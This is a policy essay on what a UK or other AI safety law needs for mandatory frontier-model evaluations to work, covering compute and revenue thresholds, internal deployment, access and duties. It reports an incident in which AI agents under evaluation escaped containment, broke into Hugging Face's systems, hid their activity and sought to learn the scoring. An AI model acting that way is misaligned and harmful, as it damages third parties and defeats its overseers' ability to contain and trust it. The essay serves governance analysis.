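# What an AI safety law must contain for mandatory model evaluations to work

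## What a mandatory evaluation regime is and which laws exist

A mandatory evaluation regime is a set of legal rules that require developers of frontier AI models to have those models tested for dangerous abilities and failures, and to answer to a public authority for the results. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A developer is the company that trains such a model and releases or uses it (EU law says "provider"). Testing began as a voluntary practice, in which developers test their own models and some also let government bodies or private testers examine them before release. Lawmakers who want to make testing mandatory have to decide whom the law binds, what counts as a test, who runs it, and what happens when a model does badly.

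### What a safety evaluation can show

A safety evaluation is a structured test or investigation of what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards hold. For example, a model could enable a person with little training to break into a hospital's computer network. A capability test measures whether the model can do the work at all. The evaluator builds a practice network with known weaknesses, uses a version of the model that does not refuse, gives it ordinary hacking tools, and records how far it gets and how much human help it needs. In red-teaming, skilled people probe the model without a fixed script, looking for dangerous behaviour that the capability test's designer did not anticipate. A safeguard test uses the model as customers get it, with refusals and filters on, and measures how much effort a determined user needs to get the same help from it.

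The evaluator may also review a safety case, which is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use. This is closer to auditing than to experiment. For example, if the developer argues that the model is safe because filters catch requests for help with an attack, the reviewer checks whether the safeguard test included the tricks that real attackers use, and whether the filters also run on the version that business customers buy.

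An evaluation can prove that a model has a dangerous capability, but it can only provide evidence that the model lacks one. If the model breaks into the practice network in three of ten attempts, the evaluator knows that it can. Ten failures are less conclusive. Even if results vary only by chance, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰ falls to 0.05). An attacker who can try a thousand times needs only a small chance of success on each try. The same model may also succeed a month later with better prompts or tools.

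Measuring a model's ability also doesn't settle what to do about it, because someone still has to weigh its beneficial uses against the risk. The same skill that can break into a hospital's computer systems can find the vulnerabilities the hospital needs to fix. In two pilot projects, the British government used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister.

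Evaluations can themselves go wrong. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an incident during an internal evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their contained environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A model with that motive may behave differently outside the test, so its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Because all this happened during a company's internal testing, a legal duty that began only at public release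 would have come too late.

### The links a regime needs

For a test to change what a developer does, several things have to hold at once:

1. The law covers the developer and the model.
2. A duty to evaluate applies to them.
3. An evaluator gets enough access to do the work.
4. Someone judges the result against a standard.
5. An authority can act on that judgement.
6. Someone repeats the work as the model and its uses change.

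All of these must work, because strength in one does not make up for failure in another. For example, even an excellent laboratory cannot test a model it never receives.

Coverage is the easiest part of a regime to overlook. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British statute that bound only companies established in Britain would not cover most frontier models. A badly placed threshold can also leave models out. For instance, a threshold based on the computing power used in training would miss a model that reached the same ability with less.

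Britain's experience shows that a public evaluator may not get the models it needs to test if developers have no legal duty to provide them and it has no right of access. The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 to test new models before and after release. By 2024, a committee of MPs had found that AISI could not get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported this finding and the MPs' call for the next government to identify any developers that had refused access, contrary to what they had agreed at the international summit of November 2023.

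In October 2026, the government still had to negotiate for access to models. Ministers had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government, at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, as Narayan told Parliament. They succeeded for the time being, and AISI was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But because this access depended on negotiation, the government could still lose it.

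The fourth link breaks when nobody has settled whose judgement counts. If AISI concludes that a model's safeguards fail and the developer concludes that they are good enough, the developer's view prevails under a voluntary arrangement, because the developer decides whether to release the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. A standard written into law would help AISI in such a dispute, and it would also protect the developer against an evaluator who makes the requirements stricter after seeing the result.

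In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, the UK's AI minister drew a parallel with the history of factory regulation (Narayan, 2026). Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. Britain created an inspectorate only in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a state needs institutions with deep expertise as well as laws. That is right, but the UK has the opposite problem with AI, because AISI has more than a hundred technical specialists and no statute for them to enforce.

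Finally, evaluations have to be kept up to date. A developer may update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, and each change makes the model less like the one the evaluator tested. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, a later test can still reveal a danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the copies, so nearly all the protection has to come before release.

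### The laws in December 2026

Existing laws differ most in whether they require a developer to test its models. Some do, while others require the developer to publish or report what it does about risk and leave testing to its own policy.

**European Union.** The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models, its class of general-purpose models with the heaviest duties. The evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (in effect, red-teaming), and developers must assess and reduce the risks they find. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it has powers to demand access.

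California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model crosses one. The developer chooses the tests, so it can make its framework easy to follow by promising little.

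**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires published frameworks and incident reports.

**Illinois's SB 315** is the third state law in the group. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

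**At the US federal level**, the proposals are still bills. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced models without taking part. This would create both an evaluation duty and a release gate, which is a legal condition that a developer must meet before release.

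**Australia.** The government has proposed a law on AI standards. As a proposal it obliges no developer either to test or to publish.

The **United Kingdom** has no statute on frontier models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but Rough notes that they had not used this power by mid-October 2026.

There is a serious case for requiring only disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a strong argument against listing particular tests in a statute, since the list would soon be out of date. It is a weaker argument against a statute that requires evaluation but leaves the methods to secondary rules, meaning regulations, codes and standards that officials can change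 without going back to the legislature. Disclosure is also limited because readers of a published framework can check a company's promises only against the conduct they can see, and publication alone gives no outside evaluator access to the model.

### How the UK came to have no frontier statute

Labour went into the 2024 general election promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that year, which set out the new government's legislative programme, contained a similar commitment, but no government bill followed. Rough describes how the government turned instead to other means, mainly international summits and institutions that can test models. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced a private member's bill that would have created an AI Authority and required AI businesses to open their systems to accredited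 outside auditors. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2026.

Pressure for legislation returned that summer with the escaped agents. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for new legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. This proposal was broader than a testing law because the committee was concerned about any AI system that takes part in decisions about people.

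The government's answers that autumn were not very consistent. At the Labour conference, the AI minister argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that would surpass human abilities, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. The minister saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the copyright claim to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which falls short of a ban. The larger problem with the minister's argument here is that copyright law of this kind does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain,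 and a British testing law would mostly cover those models. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

Days later, in the Narayan speech at Imperial College, the same minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The most readily available bill was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to it on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest purpose for the amendment, which is to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

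Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and sanction those that did not comply. On this reading, a model would come into scope if an energy company or a data centre used it, because its developer could then count as a critical supplier. Smith opposed the clause, mainly because Parliament would have almost no time to examine it. If Smith's reading is right, the UK was about to acquire a power to require evaluations through its cyber security law. The power would depend on who the developer's customers were, so an equally dangerous model that no essential service used could fall outside it. The bill had still not passed at the end of November.

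Meanwhile, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had opened an inquiry. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials gave evidence last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, was published on 18 November and identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The table below summarises each gap and relates it to the chain described above.

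| Gap identified by the committee | Link in the chain |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds | Judging the result |
| 2. No statutory power to obtain access to models | Access |
| 3. No independent check on developers' safety claims | Access; judging the result |
| 4. Too little control over training, containment and use inside the company before release | Duty, in its timing |
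| 5. No requirement for evidence of safety before release | Duty |
| 6. No mandatory reporting of incidents | Keeping the result current |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to act |
| 8. Weak safeguards where release is irreversible | Power to act, before release |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Outside the chain: compensation after harm |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Keeping the result current |

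This is a good first list of what a statute must provide, and most of it bears directly on testing. The fourth item addresses the Hugging Face case, where the harm came before any release. The ninth belongs to a different body of law, though the prospect of paying damages may well make developers test more carefully. The list has no separate item for money or staff, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says elsewhere that government cannot manage AI safety unless it assembles people with the right skills.

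Overall, the committee recommends legislation as part of a wider programme of targeted measures against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It warns that each has limitations if pursued alone, and asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. The government could not carry out the programme without a bill, because the programme includes a statutory duty.

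The government has not taken up that part. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, called for international agreement on a set of guardrails, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. For Britain itself, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that AISI would offer companies support with independent evaluation of their models. The announcement did not require any company to accept. Another £500 million in the Budget would go to testing frontier AI, to AI-powered cyber defences and to protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

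A week later, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that domestic legislation cannot slow the most advanced AI and that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release, and warned that Britain depends on American systems and should avoid measures that make them harder to obtain (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

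Some evidence supports the worry about access. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. But the UK had no frontier AI statute, so a duty to test cannot have caused the delays there. The four-point difference between the UK and the EU reflects all the differences between the two markets, so it is at most a loose guide to how much delay an evaluation law causes.

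Reynolds's argument about the limits of domestic law is stronger, since no British statute can govern what a company in California does with a model that never reaches Britain. But a law can apply to models sold or used in the country, wherever the developer trained them, which is how the EU Act reaches American companies. The committee's ten headings leave open which developers and models a British law should cover in this way.

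## Deciding which developers and models the law covers

Lawmakers have to identify dangerous models before anyone has tested them, so they rely on things that are easier to observe, such as the computation used to develop a model or the developer's revenue. These are imperfect proxies for danger, and they become less reliable as the technology changes. Lawmakers also have to decide when in a model's life the duty to test begins, because a law that covers the right company can still require testing too late.

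### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text.

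The usual rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations used in training is to multiply the parameters active at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. With 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. But California's law, SB 53, also counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. If the developer then uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.04 × 10²⁶ and SB 53 applies.

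The developer holds the training records, so it is usually the first to judge whether its model crosses the compute threshold. Outsiders can't see those records, so they can't easily challenge the developer's figure. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and it may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. SB 53 has no comparable procedure for claiming an exception.

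Developers can avoid a compute threshold in several ways. A developer can train a large model and then use its outputs to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation. SB 53's list of what to count does not mention the computation spent on training the large model or generating its outputs. Two unconnected companies could also divide the work. Suppose one trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the other adds 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The finished model is over the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross it, so neither company seems to qualify.

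Computation can also move from training to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that letting AI agents use more computation during a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A model below the training-compute threshold may therefore do considerably more for a user who can afford to run it for longer.

### How quickly a compute line goes out of date

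A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, even if nobody tries to avoid it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast this happens. It placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then isolated the effect of compute by comparing models within three of Meta's LLaMA families, since models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in compute. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute added about 0.168 points of capability. Frontier models were gaining about 0.297 points a year that extra compute did not explain. The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

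At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. A developer could then reproduce a model that California covers today without reaching the EU's lower threshold.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families disagree about how much capability compute buys. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement at all to a factor of 50, and a central figure of nine if they follow the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally approves of SB 53's scope, uses a much slower rate, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, and still concludes that a static line will miss powerful models. The choice of rate makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts:

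| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 1.7-fold (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

This suggests lowering the threshold over time. But there is also pressure to raise it, because developers keep training more large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that any rule of this kind must either cope with many models or raise its threshold.

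Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's aim. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise with the frontier, while one meant to cover models that can do serious harm should fall as that ability gets cheaper to develop. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because a better model exists. A testing law therefore has more reason to cover models by the harm they can do. SB 53 mostly aims to cover the most advanced models, and requires California's Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

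### What Anthropic's figures imply

The problem has already arisen. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). Whether that count includes reinforcement learning matters for SB 53. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that it does, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

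If Anthropic counts the way the statute does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. The law then doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one of them, and it only encourages the company to report serious incidents involving them.

The counts could differ in one way. SB 53 includes all the computing work a developer has done on a model's predecessors. Suppose a base model takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations and the first release adds 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵. If the developer builds its next release on top of that one with another 2 × 10²⁵, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers it. A company that counted only the new work on each release would report a much lower number. It is unclear from McCandlish's clarification how Anthropic treats such cases.

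The statement shows that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations now separates models more by how their developers built them than by what they can do. It doesn't put Anthropic outside SB 53, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and a commenter in the same thread pointed out that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more compute. It also can't confirm the sixfold rate, because it gives one company's level of compute, not a trend.

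### Developer revenue

SB 53 sets a frontier developer's duties partly by its revenue. Any frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large" one, with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

Revenue is easy to check against a company's accounts. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates under common control, so a large firm can't escape the law by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. In a July 2025 analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening startups. By September, the bill's sponsors had raised it to $500 million in response to opposition (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

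A revenue test can miss dangerous models because a model's danger doesn't depend on sales. A laboratory funded by investors or a non-profit that gives its model away may have no revenue. A fast-growing company can also stay exempt for up to a year after passing the threshold, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic's June framework for federal legislation (Anthropic, 2026) would partly fix this by covering developers that train models above 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has no revenue. But the revenue test would count only AI income, which invites disputes at companies such as cloud providers that bundle AI into other products and decide how to divide the income.

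### Measured capability

Directly measured capability is the criterion closest to the purpose of a testing law. The EU Act's formal criterion is "high-impact capabilities", and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Anthropic's framework also says that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

If the law covers models based on their capabilities, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A short screening test would largely solve this problem. Everyone would use the same fixed set of tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, and a model with a high score would be subject to the law's full requirements.

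A developer could manipulate a screening test to stay below the threshold. AISI found that scores change with how much computation an agent may use, so the developer could run the test on a small computing budget. It could also use poor prompts or submit a version of the model that refuses dangerous tasks. The rules therefore have to specify the computing budget, the tools and the model version, and the regulator should be able to repeat the test. A developer that fails should be able to challenge how the test was run, but not whether the law should use it.

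A single general score is a poor substitute for tests of particular dangers. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicted lower scores than Claude models actually achieved on a coding benchmark, and higher scores than they achieved on one involving images. A model that specialises in hacking could have an unremarkable overall score.

Developers are also discussing pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their progress. Pretraining loss is hard to fake if everyone measures it on the same text, and developers know it early. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A law that relied on pretraining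 loss would miss those gains.

### Number of users

The number of users measures how far a harm could spread. The EU Act lets the Commission consider it as one factor, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. The number is useful for assessing slow, widespread harms, such as a fault in a model that many banks rely on, but is little help in assessing a model that could help one person do great damage.

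Counting users is also difficult. Nobody registers to run a copy of an open-weight model, and a model in internal use has no outside users. A developer that sells through a cloud platform may have one registered customer but millions of people using its model. Developers can keep their counts low by selling through intermediaries, so a rule should require them to count, or at least estimate, the people their resellers serve.

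### Designation by the regulator

Under the EU Act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest. Designation is the hardest test to design around, because the Commission can consider a model's compute, benchmark scores and reach together.

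But the authority can designate only models it knows about, and it may not learn about a cheap and capable one until it is released. It may also be reluctant to designate a politically important company. Developers, for their part, can reasonably complain that they cannot plan for a rule that depends on an official's judgement.

California's vetoed SB 1047 of 2024 would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes a new law. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

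SB 53 instructs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. A capability threshold can't be applied before training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. This is a good reason to keep a compute figure as the early warning and use capability to correct it. That approach fits the advice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) that regulators should update compute thresholds and complement them with other measures.

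### When the duty starts

A duty could begin at four points: during training, before internal deployment, before release, and after a material change to the model. Most existing laws focus on release. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer "deploys" a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. This exclusion is sensible, but a developer could abuse it by calling its early customers evaluators.

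Starting during training lets the developer change course before doing so becomes expensive. But an unfinished model is a poor guide to the finished one, and a training run produces many intermediate versions. A workable compromise is to require a notice when training starts and a short screening test each time cumulative compute doubles past a set figure. That means only three tests between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended in November that the state require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment".

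#### Internal deployment

The Hugging Face break-in is one reason to cover internal deployment. Another is that internal models help build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and the public cannot check the basis of the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A developer that gains from strong internal models also has a reason to delay release, and a law that covered only released models would let it delay testing too.

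However, almost everything an AI laboratory does is internal use of a model. If every experiment needed an evaluation first, research would be much slower, including research on safety. A regulator might receive thousands of filings about models never used for anything important. A rule against using untested models would also forbid testing them, because testing is itself a form of internal use.

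These objections support a narrow trigger rather than no trigger. SB 53 already makes large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". A testing law could start the duty when a model can act on the company's live systems, for example by changing code or launching training runs, or when staff outside the team testing it use it routinely. Before that point, the developer could experiment freely in a contained environment, provided the containment met a standard.

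The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so it misses much of the internal use that matters. Coverage also achieves little if the duties attached to it are narrow. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, even though the law expressly deals with internal use.

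#### Material changes and fine-tuned versions

SB 53 applies again when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but it lets large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as one. A developer could choose a threshold so high that ordinary updates never meet it.

Lawmakers have tried to use compute to decide when the law should cover a modified model. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. These thresholds rightly exclude thousands of small businesses, since most of them only adapt a model to their own documents or customers. But removing a model's refusals takes very little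 computation, so a compute test misses one of the most dangerous modifications.

A better definition of a material change would include any of the following, measured from the last full evaluation:

- additional training above a set share of the model's total compute, with successive updates added together;
- new tools or permissions, such as access to the internet or the ability to run for days without supervision;
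- the removal or weakening of a safeguard that the last evaluation relied on;
- a clear rise in the score on the screening test;
- a wider form of release, above all the publication of the model's weights.

Adding updates together matters because developers often make many small ones. If the limit is a third of the original compute and each update adds a tenth, the fourth update triggers a new evaluation, but no update would trigger one if each were counted separately. Security patches and corrections that don't change the model's abilities would need only a short record.

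The original developer should have to test the modifications it can foresee other companies making, because it knows the model best. A company that modifies the model should take over the duty to test if it adds a great deal of training, or if it removes safeguards and offers the result to the public.

#### Open-weight models

Coverage criteria based on money or user numbers work badly for open-weight models, yet these models have the greatest need for evaluation before release because nobody can recall the copies. Under SB 53, a low-revenue laboratory that released the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce only the basic report, without a summary of any risk assessment.

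The law should cover open models on the same criterion as closed ones, because exempting them would give developers a reason to publish their weights to avoid testing. Opponents of coverage are right that open models let universities and small companies do independent research, including safety research, and reduce dependence on a few large firms. But these benefits are much the same if the developer first spends some weeks on testing. Opponents are also right that a developer cannot control what users do with open weights after release. That is a reason not to hold the developer responsible for every later misuse, but the law can still require it to test for easily foreseeable misuse before it decides whether to release the weights.

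### The small-developer objection

The main political objection to a low threshold is that it will burden small companies and protect large ones. In an October post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, predicted that a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November, he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

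The objection is partly right. An evaluation costs a small company as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's budget, and the number of models above 10²⁵ will probably keep growing. But the hundredfold gap is misleading. By Anthropic's own figures, some models that advanced the frontier were below 10²⁶, less than ten times the proposed threshold. The framework Anthropic published in June also covers a developer only if it exceeds a revenue or spending threshold. A startup below both would have no obligations under the framework, whatever models it trained.

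That reply leaves dangerous models from small companies outside the law. SB 53's own findings accept that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and the sixfold rate suggests this will happen soon. It would be better to vary the duty instead of the coverage. A small developer whose model crosses the compute line would send a one-page notice and run a standard screening test, which the regulator could carry out free of charge. If the model did badly, the full duty would apply regardless of the company's size, since a small company with a dangerous model has no good reason to be exempt. Most startups would then face a few days' work.

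### A drafting pattern

A statute that puts all this together needs four parts. The criterion belongs in the statute itself, because it is a political choice about which harms matter and should not go out of date. For example:

> This Act applies to a general-purpose AI model if it is reasonably foreseeable that the model, with tools and modifications available to its likely users, could materially contribute to severe harm.

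A drafter could borrow SB 53's definition of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

The compute figure and the screening test belong in secondary rules. Crossing the compute figure would trigger only the notice and the screening, so the regulator could set it low. 10²⁵ is a better starting point than 10²⁶ on the evidence of 2026. The statute can address the fear of unlimited official discretion by setting a range, say from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, and requiring the regulator to consult and give reasons before moving the figure within it. The counting rules should cover distillation and models that several companies train in turn.

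Regular reviews keep the compute threshold up to date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the threshold could be off by a factor of six before an annual review corrects it, or by about 2.4 before a six-monthly one. Six-monthly reviews are worth the extra work while progress is this fast. If the regulator misses a review, the existing threshold should stay in force so that the delay doesn't end coverage.

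Finally, the regulator needs the power to designate models that the figure does not cover, on stated grounds such as a screening result, a serious incident or a warning from an evaluator. The developer should get written reasons, a short period to respond and a right of appeal. The duty to test should still apply during the appeal; otherwise, a developer could release the model before the case was decided.

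## Setting the duty to test and the standard of proof

Once a law covers a model, it has to state what the developer must do and how good the evidence must be. It can impose one or more of four kinds of duty: to publish a safety framework and follow it, to evaluate the model and reduce its risks to a stated standard, to prove that the model is safe before release, and to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

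The duties differ most in what a regulator can do about a developer that tests badly but reports the tests honestly. Suppose a developer runs the model on each hacking task only once, with little computation, using a version that refuses many of the requests. The model fails nearly every task. The developer describes the tests accurately, publishes the scores and releases the model.

### Publishing a framework and following it

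*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover ten matters, including how the developer sets capability thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum quality for the tests. If the developer in the example promised one attempt per task in its framework, it has kept its promise.

California's Attorney General can also sue over a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The developer might be liable if it had written that its model "cannot carry out a serious cyberattack", since such weak tests could not support that claim. It would not be liable if it had reported only the scores. SB 53 also excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

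This kind of duty can also discourage ambitious promises, because a detailed framework gives the Attorney General more to enforce. A developer that regrets a promise can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

It still makes sense to start here, because legislators in 2025 knew little about which safety practices worked and the companies held much of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and public bodies checking their claims. In the example, outsiders would at least learn that the tests were weak and could criticise the developer, but the state could not order it to test again.

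### Evaluating and mitigating to a stated standard

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluations of systemic-risk models to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Under this standard, the AI Office could act against the developer in the example by showing that competent evaluators at the time used more attempts, more computation and a version of the model that did not refuse requests.

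The wording has an awkward feature, however. Evaluators need time to standardise a protocol, and by then it may no longer be state of the art. The EU's Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a risk assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks. The developer must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
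2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations together with other evidence such as past incidents and forecasts.
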